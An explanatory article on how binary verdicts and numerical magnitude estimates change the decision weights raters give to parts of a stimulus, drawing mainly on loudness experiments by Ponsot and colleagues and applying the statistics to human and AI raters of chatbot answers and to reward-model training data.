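# How response format changes the weights raters give to what they judge: binary choice, magnitude estimation and AI evaluation

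## Decision weights and the formats in which judgments are collected

People rarely give every part of what they judge the same influence. A listener judging the loudness of a passing lorry may rely mostly on the sound of its approach, and a person rating a chatbot's answer may rely partly on its length. Psychologists call the strength of each influence a decision weight. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, but it applies equally well to the people and AI systems that judge AI outputs. The kind of answer raters are asked to give, such as a verdict or a number, may change the weights.

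In *Temporal weighting of loudness*, Ponsot, Susini and Oberfeld (2016) tested whether the response format changes how much the beginning and end of a sound contribute to judgments of its loudness. Two small groups of listeners judged hissing noises that lasted three seconds and changed in level every quarter of a second. In one task, a listener might call a noise "loud"; in the other, the same listener might give it a number, such as 40. The researchers expected similar weights in both tasks, since both should draw on the same impression of overall loudness, but the weights differed.

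### The weighted sum

Researchers usually model such a judgment as a sum. Let x₁ to xₙ stand for the parts of the stimulus, which in the example are the levels of the twelve quarter-second segments. Each part has a weight, w, and together they produce an internal quantity D, the decision variable:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + noise

The statistical noise, which is separate from the hiss, is whatever makes the same person answer the same stimulus differently on two occasions. When D is high, the listener says "loud" or, if asked for a number, gives a large one.

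The sum is an assumption about how answers depend on the parts, not a claim that listeners do this arithmetic in their heads. Researchers can vary the parts at random over hundreds of trials and estimate the weights by regression. A weight of zero means that the segment had no influence on the decision, as Fischenich, Hots and colleagues (2021) explain in *Temporal loudness weights*. If the weight is positive, a higher level in that segment made listeners more likely to answer "louder".

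Raw weights depend on the units of the answer, so to compare tasks, researchers rescale them into relative weights, whose absolute values add up to 1. With twelve segments, even weighting gives each segment 1/12, or about 0.083. If the first segment has a relative weight of 0.16 and the last has 0.08, a given increase in the first segment moves the judgment twice as far as the same increase in the last. Extra weight on early segments is called a primacy effect, and extra weight on late segments is called a recency effect.

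Equal weighting is a natural benchmark because, when every segment carries the same information about the right answer, a listener who weights them all equally will be right most often. Some standard measures of noise exposure also count each moment equally. Human listeners mostly don't weight sounds this way. Ponsot and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the first 100 to 300 milliseconds of a sound counted more than the rest.

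The parts can also be attributes of a chatbot's answer, such as accuracy, length or a confident tone, rather than moments in time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) expresses the score of an AI response as a weighted sum of its features. Raters may also give weight to attributes they weren't asked to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews studies in which raters overestimated how factual assertive answers were and preferred answers that agreed with the user. Weights on attributes are harder to estimate than weights on segments because attributes often vary together. An experimenter can make the fifth segment of a noise louder without changing the others, but a longer answer is often more detailed too.

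### Weights, bias and sensitivity

The term "decision weight" has another, better-known meaning in prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. There, decision weights replace the probabilities of outcomes when a person values a gamble. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* describes these weights as generally exaggerating low probabilities and understating high ones. A psychophysical decision weight is how much a person's judgment relies on one part of a stimulus, such as the first half-second of a noise, and involves no probabilities of outcomes.

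Response bias can also make a rater say "louder" more often without changing the weight given to any part of the sound. Fischenich and colleagues model the decision as a weighted sum minus a constant c, the criterion. The listener answers "louder" when the sum exceeds c and "softer" when it falls short. If c drops, the listener answers "louder" more often, but the weight of each segment stays the same. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* points out that observers set the criterion partly according to the rewards for correct detections and the penalties for false alarms.

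When people answer with numbers, the way they use those numbers is a rough counterpart to bias. Ponsot and colleagues let listeners choose their own scale, and in the first of their two experiments the constant that scaled each listener's numbers ranged from about 10 to more than 120. Multiplying every answer by ten changes a listener's scale but not the relative weights.

Sensitivity is the ability to tell stimuli apart. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of such decisions, measures it by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average internal responses to two kinds of stimulus divided by the spread of the noise. Less noise therefore means a higher d′. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* gives the formula for computing it from answers:

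d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H, the hit rate, is the share of the louder sounds that the listener calls "loud", and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of the softer sounds that the listener calls "loud". z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The same two rates yield a standardized measure of bias, −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception* applies this measure to a task very similar to loud/soft, in which people called single stimuli "strong" or "weak".

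A listener's bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. Suppose a listener says "loud" to 80% of the louder sounds and 30% of the softer ones on Monday, then to 90% and 47% on Tuesday. Sensitivity is about 1.4 on both days, but the bias measure falls from −0.16 to −0.60. The listener has become more willing to say "loud" but no better at hearing the difference. We would need the decision weights, which these percentages don't provide, to tell which part of the sound the listener was relying on.

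Weights and sensitivity affect each other in practice, because a listener who relies on the wrong part of a sound will make more mistakes. Oberfeld, Kuta and Jesteadt (2013), in *Factors Limiting Performance in a Multitone Intensity-Discrimination Task*, played sequences of five tones that alternated between loud and soft. In one task, listeners had to detect an increase in intensity that occurred only in the soft tones. The ideal weight for the loud tones was therefore zero, but they still influenced listeners' decisions. A poor score in such a task can come from misplaced weights or from internal noise, so the experimenters had to estimate the two separately. Similarly, if raters are more accurate with one response format than with another, that doesn't necessarily mean their weights have changed.

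### Ways of asking

In binary discrimination, the rater chooses between two answers. In the one-stimulus version, the rater hears a single sound and classifies it. Fischenich and colleagues asked listeners whether each noise was louder or softer than the earlier ones in the same block, so the listeners had to compare it with a "virtual standard" built up from those trials. Answers could still be right or wrong, because the program drew the levels on each trial from one of two distributions, with averages of about 56 and 54 decibels. In the two-stimulus version, the rater hears two sounds one after the other and says which was louder. According to Ponsot and colleagues, earlier loudness studies obtained very similar weights from the two versions. This is some evidence that adding a second stimulus needn't change the weights by itself, at least for short sounds.

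In magnitude estimation, raters respond with any number they choose. The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s as a direct measure of sensation, and in its original form the experimenter provides a reference stimulus and assigns it a number. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, describe the usual procedure for brightness. If the reference is 10, a patch that looks twice as bright should get 20, and one that looks half as bright should get 5. They suspected that many people can't do this consistently. Everything dimmer than the reference has to fit between 0 and 10, while everything brighter can get any number above 10, and a person who thinks in differences rather than ratios will be reluctant to use the very large numbers the method requires.

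Stevens later argued for dropping the reference, according to the review *Measuring vection*. Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, went further and claimed that people bring their own scale to the task. They told listeners to choose any positive number, including fractions and decimals, that felt as large as the sound was loud, and not to worry about their previous answers. Their evidence included another researcher's older experiment, in which listeners were told at the start that a certain tone was a 10. The tone recurred without its label, and by the end of the series listeners rated it 2.08 on average. Ponsot and colleagues used the version without a reference.

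A rating limits the rater to a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. On a visual analogue scale, the rater marks a point on a line between two labelled ends, and the experimenter converts the position into a number. Both scales have a maximum, and raters reach it. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), human annotators rated chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and gave a large proportion of them a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model doing the same job, gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. This gap reflects how the raters used the scale and is not by itself evidence about their weights. But a ceiling can hide weights, because an answer that already has a 7 cannot score higher for being better.

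Pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two stimuli and picks one, can also use a graded scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a five-point version for chatbot answers that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version that has no midpoint, so raters cannot choose a tie.

### Two dimensions of format

These procedures differ in what raters see and in the kind of answer they give. Combining these two differences gives four types of procedure.

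| | Binary answer | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One stimulus** | "Loud" or "soft"; thumbs up or down | Magnitude estimation without a reference; 1-to-7 rating; visual analogue scale |
| **Two stimuli together** | Pairwise choice ("first" or "second") | Graded pairwise preference; magnitude estimation with the reference in view |

These categories overlap a little. Mertens and colleagues showed the reference and the test patch on the screen at the same time, so their form of magnitude estimation belongs in the bottom row, but a procedure that shows the reference once and then removes it belongs most of the way towards the top row. Many pairwise tasks allow a third answer, "equal", so they are not strictly binary. A rater who sees one stimulus at a time still compares it with something, if only the last few stimuli.

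Both tasks in the loudness comparison are in the top row. Ponsot and colleagues chose the one-stimulus version of discrimination because magnitude estimation also presents sounds one by one. In their second experiment, they also drew the sounds for both tasks from the same distributions, so the main difference between the tasks was the kind of answer listeners gave.

Studies of AI outputs usually change both the type of response and the number of answers shown. Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between two answers, with "equal" as an option. If accuracy counts for more in the second task, the cause may be having to give a verdict instead of a number, or the second answer may have exposed an error that the annotator would have missed in the first one alone. This kind of comparison can show that format matters, but not which feature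 of the format is responsible. Separating the two requires a third condition, such as graded preferences between the same pairs, or a thumbs up or down on each answer by itself.

### Reward models

Developers of AI systems face this choice when they build a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs. They use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers or to train another model. People can't judge every output, so developers fit the model to a limited set of judgments, and the format of those judgments determines what there is to fit. With ratings, as Bansal and colleagues did it, the developer rescales the 1-to-7 marks to lie between 0 and 1 and trains the model to reproduce them. With pairwise choices, the usual assumption is that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores, R(a) − R(b).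 Training then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and nobody has to supply an absolute mark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of pairwise data to its simplicity and its natural fit with such models. When the judge is itself a language model, however, *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that pairwise judging takes roughly thirty times as many calls as direct scoring from 0 to 5. Direct scores are quicker to collect but more prone to drift as the judge works through the material. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. Developers may also change the format after collecting the judgments. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preferences on the eight-point scale, and the developers reduced each mark to a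 binary signal before training the reward model.

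## How weights are recovered from binary answers and from numbers

A single answer can't reveal a rater's weights, because any segment of a noise may have led the listener to call it "loud". Over several hundred noises, though, the segments that matter to the listener tend to be louder than usual on trials answered "loud", while the other segments are not. Researchers call the search for such patterns perceptual weight analysis, or psychophysical reverse correlation.

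Ahumada and Lovell used an early form of the method in 1971, and Bruce Berg developed it into a way to measure weights in 1989. Berg took one component of a sound at a time and plotted how often the listener gave a certain answer against the level of that component, ignoring the others. A steep curve meant a heavy weight and a flat curve meant none. He called this COSS analysis, for "conditional on a single stimulus", and Pedersen and Ellermeier (2008) describe it as the pioneering method in a family of methods. Saberi (1994) applied it to trains of 2 to 16 clicks, adding a small random change to each click's delay between the two ears. Listeners said whether the sound came from the left or the right, and Saberi calculated a weight for each click from their answers.

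Stecker and Hafter (2002) describe the method as relating random variation in the components to variation in the responses, whether the listener is detecting something or placing it on a scale. Because the method doesn't require binary answers, it is suitable for comparing response formats.

### The procedure

In *Temporal weights in loudness*, Fischenich, Hots and colleagues (2019) used the usual method. Each noise lasted about a second and had ten segments. On every trial, the computer drew each segment's level independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 decibels. The levels had to vary independently because if, for example, the third and fourth segments always rose and fell together, no analysis could separate their effects on the listener's judgment.

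The rule of thumb in this research is 100 trials per segment, so each listener judged 1,000 noises in each of five conditions. Listeners got feedback on the first seven trials of each block to help them settle on a criterion, and the researchers excluded those trials from the analysis. The researchers set the average levels so that listeners would be right about 70% of the time, because in a much easier task, small changes in one segment would rarely affect a listener's answer.

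The researchers then ran a regression for each listener and condition, with the ten levels as predictors and the answer as the outcome. Finally, they rescaled the ten coefficients so that their absolute values averaged 1. Most of the studies discussed here make the absolute values add up to 1 instead, but with ten segments the only difference is that every relative weight is ten times as large.

When listeners answer with numbers, the noises must differ enough for listeners to give them different numbers. Ponsot and colleagues therefore varied the segments with a standard deviation of 5 decibels, compared with 2 to 3 in most earlier loudness experiments.

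### Two regressions and their units

Let S stand for the same weighted sum as before, without the rater's noise and with a constant, c, added. When the answers are numbers, the usual model is linear regression:

number = S + error

The computer picks the weights and the constant c that make the squared errors as small as possible. When the answers are binary, the usual model is logistic regression, which turns S into a probability:

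p("loud") = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

If S is 0, the listener is equally likely to say "loud" or "soft". If S is 1, the probability of "loud" is 73%, and if S is 2, it is 88%. The computer picks the weights that make the listener's actual answers most probable. Ponsot and colleagues note that their two models differed only in the kind of answer on the left-hand side of the equation.

Ratings with a few ordered categories fall between these cases. Oberfeld and colleagues gave listeners four options, from "soft – rather sure" to "loud – rather sure", and fitted a single set of weights with three cut-offs, one between each pair of neighbouring categories. So a graded scale doesn't need a separate set of weights for each step.

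Linear coefficients are in points on the rater's own scale, while logistic coefficients are in log-odds, and their size depends on how noisy the rater is. Oberfeld and colleagues explain that extra internal noise flattens the curves for all the tones in a sequence but leaves the ratio between their weights unchanged. These ratios can therefore be compared across formats, unlike the raw coefficients.

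Suppose two people judge chatbot answers that vary in accuracy and length, with both attributes measured in standard deviations. Each person gives some answers a thumbs up or down and scores others from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Rater and format | Accuracy | Length | Relative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, thumbs (log-odds) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Rater A, scores (points) | 8 | 4 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
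| Rater B, thumbs (log-odds) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Rater B, scores (points) | 9 | 9 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Rater A's coefficients are much larger for scores than for thumbs, but accuracy counts twice as much as length in both formats, so there is no format effect. Rater B gives accuracy the same share as Rater A does when using thumbs, but only half of the total weight when scoring. This is a format effect, even though Rater B's score coefficient for accuracy, 9, is higher than Rater A's.

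### When the two regressions should agree

The null hypothesis is that a rater forms the same weighted sum in both tasks and only the last step, turning the sum into an answer, is different. *High-Dimensional Single-Index Models* (2024) puts linear and logistic regression into one formula that expresses this well:

answer = F(S, u)

Here u is random noise, independent of the stimulus. In linear regression, F adds the noise to S. In logistic regression, F compares the noise with a probability that depends on S and returns yes or no. Under the null hypothesis, the two formats can have different functions F, but the weights inside S are the same up to a common multiplier.

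Binary answers and numbers may still give different estimates of the weights. Linear regression assumes a straight line, but people may spread out their numbers for loud sounds and bunch them together for soft ones. This mismatch could distort the weights.

Logistic and linear regression give proportional coefficients when the predictors are Gaussian. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scaled Least Squares Estimator for GLMs in Large-Scale Problems*, credit Ronald Fisher with noticing this in the 1930s. David Brillinger proved a more general version in 1982. According to *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* (2019), he showed that least squares, the method behind linear regression, recovers the coefficients up to a common scale without estimating the curve that relates the weighted sum of the predictors to the response.

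Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to a wide class of regressions. They allowed the curve to be anything at all, provided that the answer depended on the predictors only through one weighted sum. The estimated weights are then right up to a common multiplier, given enough data and three conditions:

- The quantity that the regression minimizes must be convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped. Linear and logistic regression both satisfy this.
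- It must have a proper minimum on average. Logistic regression can fail here if the rater has no noise at all, because the fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow towards infinity.
- The average value of any combination of the predictors, given S, must change in a straight line as S changes.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. It holds for Gaussian predictors and, more broadly, for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. But the parts are independent in a typical weighting experiment, and the only elliptical distribution with independent parts is the Gaussian.

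The reason the curve drops out is fairly simple. Split each part xᵢ into a piece that S predicts and a leftover piece. The leftover is uncorrelated with S by construction, and for Gaussian variables that makes it independent of S. Since the answer depends only on S and the rater's noise, the leftover has no connection with the answer. Every link between xᵢ and the answer runs through S. If the parts are independent, the linear regression coefficient for part i is

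λwᵢ, where λ = cov(S, answer) / var(S)

The multiplier λ depends on how the rater uses the scale, but it is the same for every part, so rescaling removes it. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, prove this for correlated Gaussian predictors as well. Their proof requires a curve for which λ isn't zero, but the curve needn't be smooth. Any monotone curve, meaning one where the answer never reverses direction as S rises, meets this condition unless it is completely flat.

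For example, let accuracy and length be independent standard Gaussian variables, with S = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.4 × length. If a rater gives a thumbs up (coded 1) when S is above zero and a thumbs down (coded 0) otherwise, the linear coefficients are about 0.36 and 0.18. If a rater instead answers with the number eˢ, they are about 1.19 and 0.60. Rescaled to sum to 1, both pairs become 0.67 and 0.33. Logistic regression would give the same relative weights for the first rater if the answers were slightly noisy, because its coefficients are proportional to the linear ones when the predictors are Gaussian.

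A nonlinear use of numbers, a strict criterion or a scale with a maximum can't by itself produce a format effect in a Gaussian experiment. If a rater gives many answers a 7 out of 7, for example, the raw coefficients all shrink in the same proportion.

The answer has to move in one direction as S increases. If people rate how close a sound comes to a comfortable loudness, their ratings rise and then fall as the sound gets louder, and the rise and fall can cancel out. Balabdaoui and Thanei simulated curves that ranged from mostly rising to nearly symmetric around zero, and their estimates of the weights became much worse as the curve approached symmetry.

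These results apply to large numbers of trials. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) notes that the error of the linear estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many trials. Two formats with identical weights can still give different estimates in any one experiment.

### What can imitate a format effect

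The Gaussian condition matters most for attributes that take only a few discrete values. Suppose chatbot answers are either accurate or inaccurate and either long or short, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose also that a rater cares twice as much about accuracy as about length. If accuracy and length are each coded as +1 or −1, then S = 2 × accuracy + length. S is 3 for accurate, long answers, 1 for accurate, short ones, −1 for inaccurate, long ones, and −3 for inaccurate, short ones.

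If the rater's numbers equal S, linear regression recovers relative weights of 0.67 for accuracy and 0.33 for length. If the rater gives a thumbs up whenever S is above zero, every accurate answer gets one and no inaccurate answer does. Length never changes the verdict, so the weights appear to be 1 and 0. Noise in the rater's judgments would make this result less extreme, because length would sometimes decide a close case. If the rater answers eˢ, the curved use of numbers described above, the weights come out as 0.56 and 0.44. All three results come from the same weighted sum, but a researcher who saw only the estimates could easily conclude that answering with numbers makes people care more about length.

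The argument is much safer for loudness experiments. Fischenich and colleagues used normal distributions cut off at three standard deviations, and Ponsot and colleagues cut theirs off at two and a half, which is still close to Gaussian. Oberfeld and colleagues drew levels from a flat distribution 12 decibels wide, so the argument holds only approximately for their design.

Ponsot and colleagues converted the levels into estimated loudness before running the regressions, which skews the distribution. When they repeated the analysis with plain decibels, the weights were virtually the same. Erdogdu and colleagues show that linear and logistic coefficients stay roughly proportional for many non-Gaussian predictors. The gap shrinks as the number of predictors grows, so this result is much more reassuring for a model with 300 attributes than for one with two.

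Correlated attributes are a limited problem if they are linearly related and all included in the regression. Li and Duan's theorem and Balabdaoui and Thanei's both cover correlated predictors, although strong correlations make the estimates less precise. Leaving out an attribute is a more serious problem. If longer answers are also more detailed and detail isn't in the model, the estimated weight for length will include some of the weight that belongs to detail. If length and detail are more closely related in the answers people scored than in the answers they rated with a thumbs up or down, length will seem to count for more in scoring.

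Curved relations between attributes can distort a regression even when it leaves nothing out. *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression* (Li, 1997) develops a theory of how this happens. The length and accuracy of chatbot answers could easily be related in this way. Very short answers may be inaccurate because they omit things, and very long ones because they contain more claims that could be wrong. Accuracy would then be highest at medium lengths, and the third of Li and Duan's conditions would probably fail.

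A difference in stimulus range can also look like a difference in weights. For example, length might vary three times as much among the answers people score as among those they rate thumbs up or down. If a researcher measures length in standard deviations, its coefficient will then be three times as large for scores, even if each extra word has the same influence in both formats. Measuring length in words removes this problem, but people may still adjust their weights to the range they see.

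In loudness experiments, the range of mean levels also affects the correlation between segments of a noise. All the segments of a noise come from a distribution with the same mean, which varies from trial to trial, so a wider range of means makes the segments more correlated. In the first experiment by Ponsot and colleagues, the means spanned 3 decibels in the binary task and 21 in the number task. With a standard deviation of 5 decibels within each noise, the correlation between any two segments works out at about 0.1 in the binary task and 0.7 in the number task. The four separate means also made the overall distribution less Gaussian. These are good reasons to use the same stimuli in both tasks, as Ponsot and colleagues did in their second experiment. Oberfeld and colleagues dealt with the correlation by analysing the trials with higher and lower means separately.

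The parts may also not combine as a sum. There is good evidence of this in loudness, where louder segments tend to get more weight than softer ones, and earlier studies found weights close to zero for the quiet opening of a sound that fades in. A weight from a linear model is then an average over the stimuli in the experiment, and that average can differ between formats. Suppose length improves a chatbot's answer up to a point and makes no difference after that. If a rater gives a thumbs down only to poor answers, most of their close calls will be among short answers, where length still matters. Scores depend on the whole range, including long answers where it doesn't. Length would get a larger relative weight from the thumbs ratings than from the scores, even though the rater's view of quality was the same in both.

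### Information and noise

Binary answers also give the researcher less information. A listener who finds a noise barely loud and one who finds it deafening both answer "loud", whereas with numbers they might answer 12 and 80. If S is far from the criterion, the binary answer is nearly certain in advance, so the trial adds almost no information.

A binary answer carries at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the weights that a perfect report of the rater's impression would carry. This assumes that the rater's internal noise is Gaussian, the same in both formats, and large compared with the effect of any part of the stimulus. At that limit, which requires the rater to say "yes" half the time, matching the precision of 100 perfect reports takes about 157 binary answers. The share of information falls to 49% if 80% of the answers are "yes", and to 22% if 95% are. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down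 ratings of a chatbot that nearly always gives acceptable answers are therefore weak evidence about weights.

However, people round their numbers and drift in how they use the scale over a session, and one of Ponsot and colleagues' listeners deliberately switched to larger numbers after the first session. The advantage of numbers disappears if using the scale adds random noise with a variance more than 57% as large as that of the internal noise, so which format gives more precise weights in practice depends on the raters.

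The difference in precision can look like a format effect because of how researchers rescale the weights. A part with no influence will still have an estimated coefficient slightly above or below zero. Taking absolute values makes all these errors positive, which inflates the total that every weight is divided by.

Suppose only the first of twelve segments matters, and its coefficient is sixteen times the typical error of an estimate. Its relative weight should be 1, but the errors in the other eleven segments reduce it to about 0.65. If the errors are twice as large in the other format, it falls to about 0.48. The errors in the other segments are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel out when the researcher averages across listeners. The first segment's weight stays lower in the noisier format, which looks like a weaker primacy effect.

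Oberfeld and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. An analysis of their rescaled weights gave a significant effect that made little sense, and they traced it to spurious negative weights. The problem mostly goes away when every part has a clearly positive influence, because taking absolute values then changes nothing. When some weights are near zero, a researcher can simulate raters who have the same weights in both formats, with realistic noise and the actual number of trials, to see how large a difference between formats the analysis alone produces.

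### Measuring fit and testing for a difference

Before comparing weights, researchers can check how well each model predicts the answers. For binary answers, the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher value of S to a randomly chosen trial that the listener called "loud" than to a randomly chosen trial that the listener called "soft". The AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model. Across the 40 models that Fischenich and colleagues fitted, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 and averaged 0.76.

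For numerical answers, the usual measure of fit is R², the share of variation in the answers that the model explains. R² runs from 0 to 1 but is not on the same scale as AUC. If the predictors and noise are Gaussian and the binary answers split evenly, a rater whose numbers give an R² of 0.25 would have an AUC of about 0.73 for binary answers based on the same impressions. A reader who compared the two figures directly might wrongly conclude that the binary model fitted far better.

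R² also depends heavily on the range of the stimuli. In Ponsot and colleagues' number task, it averaged 0.74 when the mean level varied over 21 decibels, but only about 0.13 to 0.29 when they analysed each mean level separately. Most of the 0.74 came from differences in overall level between the noises, which have little to do with how listeners weighted the segments. A low R² doesn't show that the weights are wrong either, because a noisy rater's answers are hard to predict even with the right weights.

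Researchers measure how uneven a set of weights is with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Equal weights give 0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.4, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A strong primacy effect and an equally strong recency effect therefore have the same coefficient, so two response formats can have the same coefficient but very different weights. Estimation noise also raises the coefficient. If twelve segments truly have equal weights of 0.083 and each estimate has a typical error of 0.03, the coefficient will be around 0.36 instead of 0.

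The direct test for a format effect is the interaction between part and task in an analysis of variance. It is based on the differences between each listener's relative weights in the two tasks. For example, relative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for numbers and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for verdicts give differences of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. If the weights are the same in both tasks, these differences should scatter around zero across listeners. A significant interaction means that the differences are more consistent across listeners than chance would explain. The overall effect of task is uninformative when all the weights are positive, because they then add up to 1 in both tasks.

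If numbers shift half of the listeners towards the beginning of the sound and the other half towards the end, the shifts cancel out and the interaction may be close to zero, so the test can miss them. Checking for this requires analysing each listener separately. Li and Duan's results help here because they show that tests of hypotheses that don't depend on scale, such as whether the first and last segments have equal weight, remain valid after a correction even if the regression assumes the wrong curve, provided the predictors are elliptical. A researcher still has to test the difference between formats directly, because a primacy effect that is significant with numbers and just short of significance with verdicts may be the same size in both.

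## The direct comparison: loudness judged by a binary verdict and by a number

Ponsot and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have measured the same listeners' loudness weights with both binary verdicts and numbers. Earlier studies of how these weights change over the course of a sound had all used binary verdicts, so nobody knew whether listeners gave the opening extra weight because of how people hear loudness or because of the task. The team expected a clear primacy effect in both tasks, probably with a weaker recency effect.

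### The first experiment

Seven listeners, aged 23 to 31, did both tasks. The noises lasted three seconds and had quarter-second segments, whereas most earlier experiments had used sounds of about a second with segments of a tenth of a second. The segments had to be longer because their levels varied so much that a loud segment could partly mask a much softer one after it. Longer segments with smoothed joins reduce this problem.

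The experimenters told listeners to judge the loudness of the whole sound in both tasks, and to choose each number without regard to their earlier ones. Some listeners gave all their verdicts before any numbers, and the others did the reverse.

In Experiment 1, the tasks differed in more than the kind of answer. Experiment 2 removed most of the other differences.

| | Experiment 1, verdicts | Experiment 1, numbers | Experiment 2, both tasks |
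|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of a noise | 63.5 or 66.5 dB | 54, 61, 68 or 75 dB | 63.5 or 66.5 dB |
| Feedback | Percentage correct after each block | None | None |
| Schedule | Three one-hour sessions | Five one-hour sessions | Six one-hour sessions, switching task every 90 trials |
| Practice (not analysed) | 450 verdicts | First 10 trials of each session with fluctuating noises | 180 trials of each task |
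| Analysed trials per listener | 900 | 960 | 900 in each task |

The weights differed between the two formats. When listeners gave numbers, the first three segments (the first 750 milliseconds) counted for more than the rest, and the end of the sound got no extra weight. When they gave binary verdicts, the first segment and the last three got a little extra weight. The interaction between segment and task, which tests whether the listeners' weights changed consistently, was F(11, 66) = 5.014, p < 0.001. F compares the change that listeners share with the variation between them, and it would be around 1 if the format made no difference.

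The shared change accounted for 46% of the variation in how weights changed between the tasks. With seven listeners and twelve segments, chance alone would produce about 14%. The fifth segment also got more weight than other segments in the middle of the sound. The team had no explanation for this, and with only seven listeners it may well be due to chance.

The most serious rival explanation was the wider range of levels in the number task. The four average levels were 7 decibels apart, so the opening of a noise was often enough to identify its average level. A listener who heard levels perfectly and went by the average of the first three segments would pick the right one about 85% of the time. In the verdict task, where the two averages were only 3 decibels apart, the same strategy would work about 71% of the time. Listeners may therefore have based their numbers on the beginning because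 it was already a good guide.

Ponsot and colleagues checked part of this by analysing the four average levels separately. The primacy effect was still visible at 61, 68 and 75 decibels, though not at 54, and the weights did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.071). So early segments influenced the numbers even among noises with the same average level. But a listener who had learned to settle on a number early would probably do that at every level, so this analysis couldn't rule out an effect of range.

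The range also affected how people used numbers. The team described each listener's numbers with a power function:

E = kpᵃ

E is the number the listener gives, p is the sound pressure, k is the listener's personal scale and a is the exponent, which determines how fast the numbers grow with pressure. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the pressure (an increase of about 6 decibels) multiplies the number by about 1.4. The average exponent was 0.50 for the steady noises judged in listeners' first session of the number task, but 0.39 for the fluctuating ones, which covered a slightly wider range. Earlier research had also found that exponents shrink as the range grows.

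The two tasks also differed in feedback. After each block of verdicts, a screen showed listeners the percentage they had got right, which could have encouraged them to use the whole sound. The number task gave no such feedback, because listeners chose their own numbers and there were no right answers.

### The second experiment

In the second experiment, Ponsot and colleagues had seven new listeners do both tasks with the noises from the verdict task. The listeners kept switching between tasks, so practice or tiredness over the course of the study could hardly explain a difference in weights. Any habits they carried from one block to the next would probably have made the weights in the two tasks more alike.

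The noises now varied so little that the experimenters told listeners beforehand to use as many different numbers as possible. The verdict task had no matching instruction, which was the only remaining difference between the tasks besides the kind of answer. Listeners managed to use a range of numbers, and the average exponent for fluctuating noises was 0.52, close to the 0.49 for steady ones. But some listeners were much less consistent than others. The segments' loudness explained 64% of the variation in one person's numbers and only 14% in another's.

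The weights were much like the earlier ones. Those for numerical judgments showed a clear primacy effect and no recency effect, while those for binary verdicts were slightly higher at the beginning and end of the sound than in the middle. The interaction was F(11, 66) = 4.480, p = 0.026.

This p-value is much weaker than the one in Experiment 1, although F is only a little lower. Much of the difference comes from one listener, S9, who based his verdicts entirely on the last three segments. The standard analysis assumes that the differences between segments vary about equally across listeners, and S9's extreme weights violated this assumption. The usual correction is to reduce the degrees of freedom, the two numbers in brackets after F. Experiment 1 needed no correction, but in Experiment 2 it reduced 11 and 66 to about 2.4 and 14.5, which makes the same F much weaker evidence. When the team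 left S9 out, the correction was milder and the interaction was F(11, 55) = 5.269, p = 0.001.

Without S9, the shared change made up 51% of the variation. The article gives 43% for this and 51% for the overall effect of segment, but the F values imply that the two figures were swapped.

S9 told the experimenter that he had used this strategy on purpose, although he knew he was supposed to judge the whole sound in both tasks. He had no clear explanation for it. Leaving him out makes sense for estimating the typical pattern, but he is also the most extreme example of weights changing with the response format.

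### How much the result can bear

The finding comes from fourteen people. Small groups are normal in this kind of research, where each person judges hundreds of sounds, and the second group confirmed the first group's result. But the shape of the verdict weights remains uncertain. When Ponsot and colleagues analysed the verdicts alone, the weights were not significantly uneven in Experiment 1 (p = 0.149) or in Experiment 2 without S9 (p = 0.051). The number weights were clearly uneven in both experiments (p < 0.001).

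A conference abstract by Ponsot and colleagues adds to the doubt about primacy in verdicts. They described two experiments of the same design, also with seven listeners each, and reported "only recency effects" for verdicts. In the later article, they reported a small primacy effect as well. For numbers, they reported primacy without recency both times. The data are probably the same, so the primacy effect for verdicts seems to have been weak enough for the team to report it in the article but not in the abstract.

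The safest reading is that listeners gave the opening more weight relative to the end when they responded with numbers than when they made a binary choice. Even this goes slightly beyond the tests, because the interaction covers all twelve segments at once and the article has no separate test of whether the weights on the first or last segments differed between the tasks.

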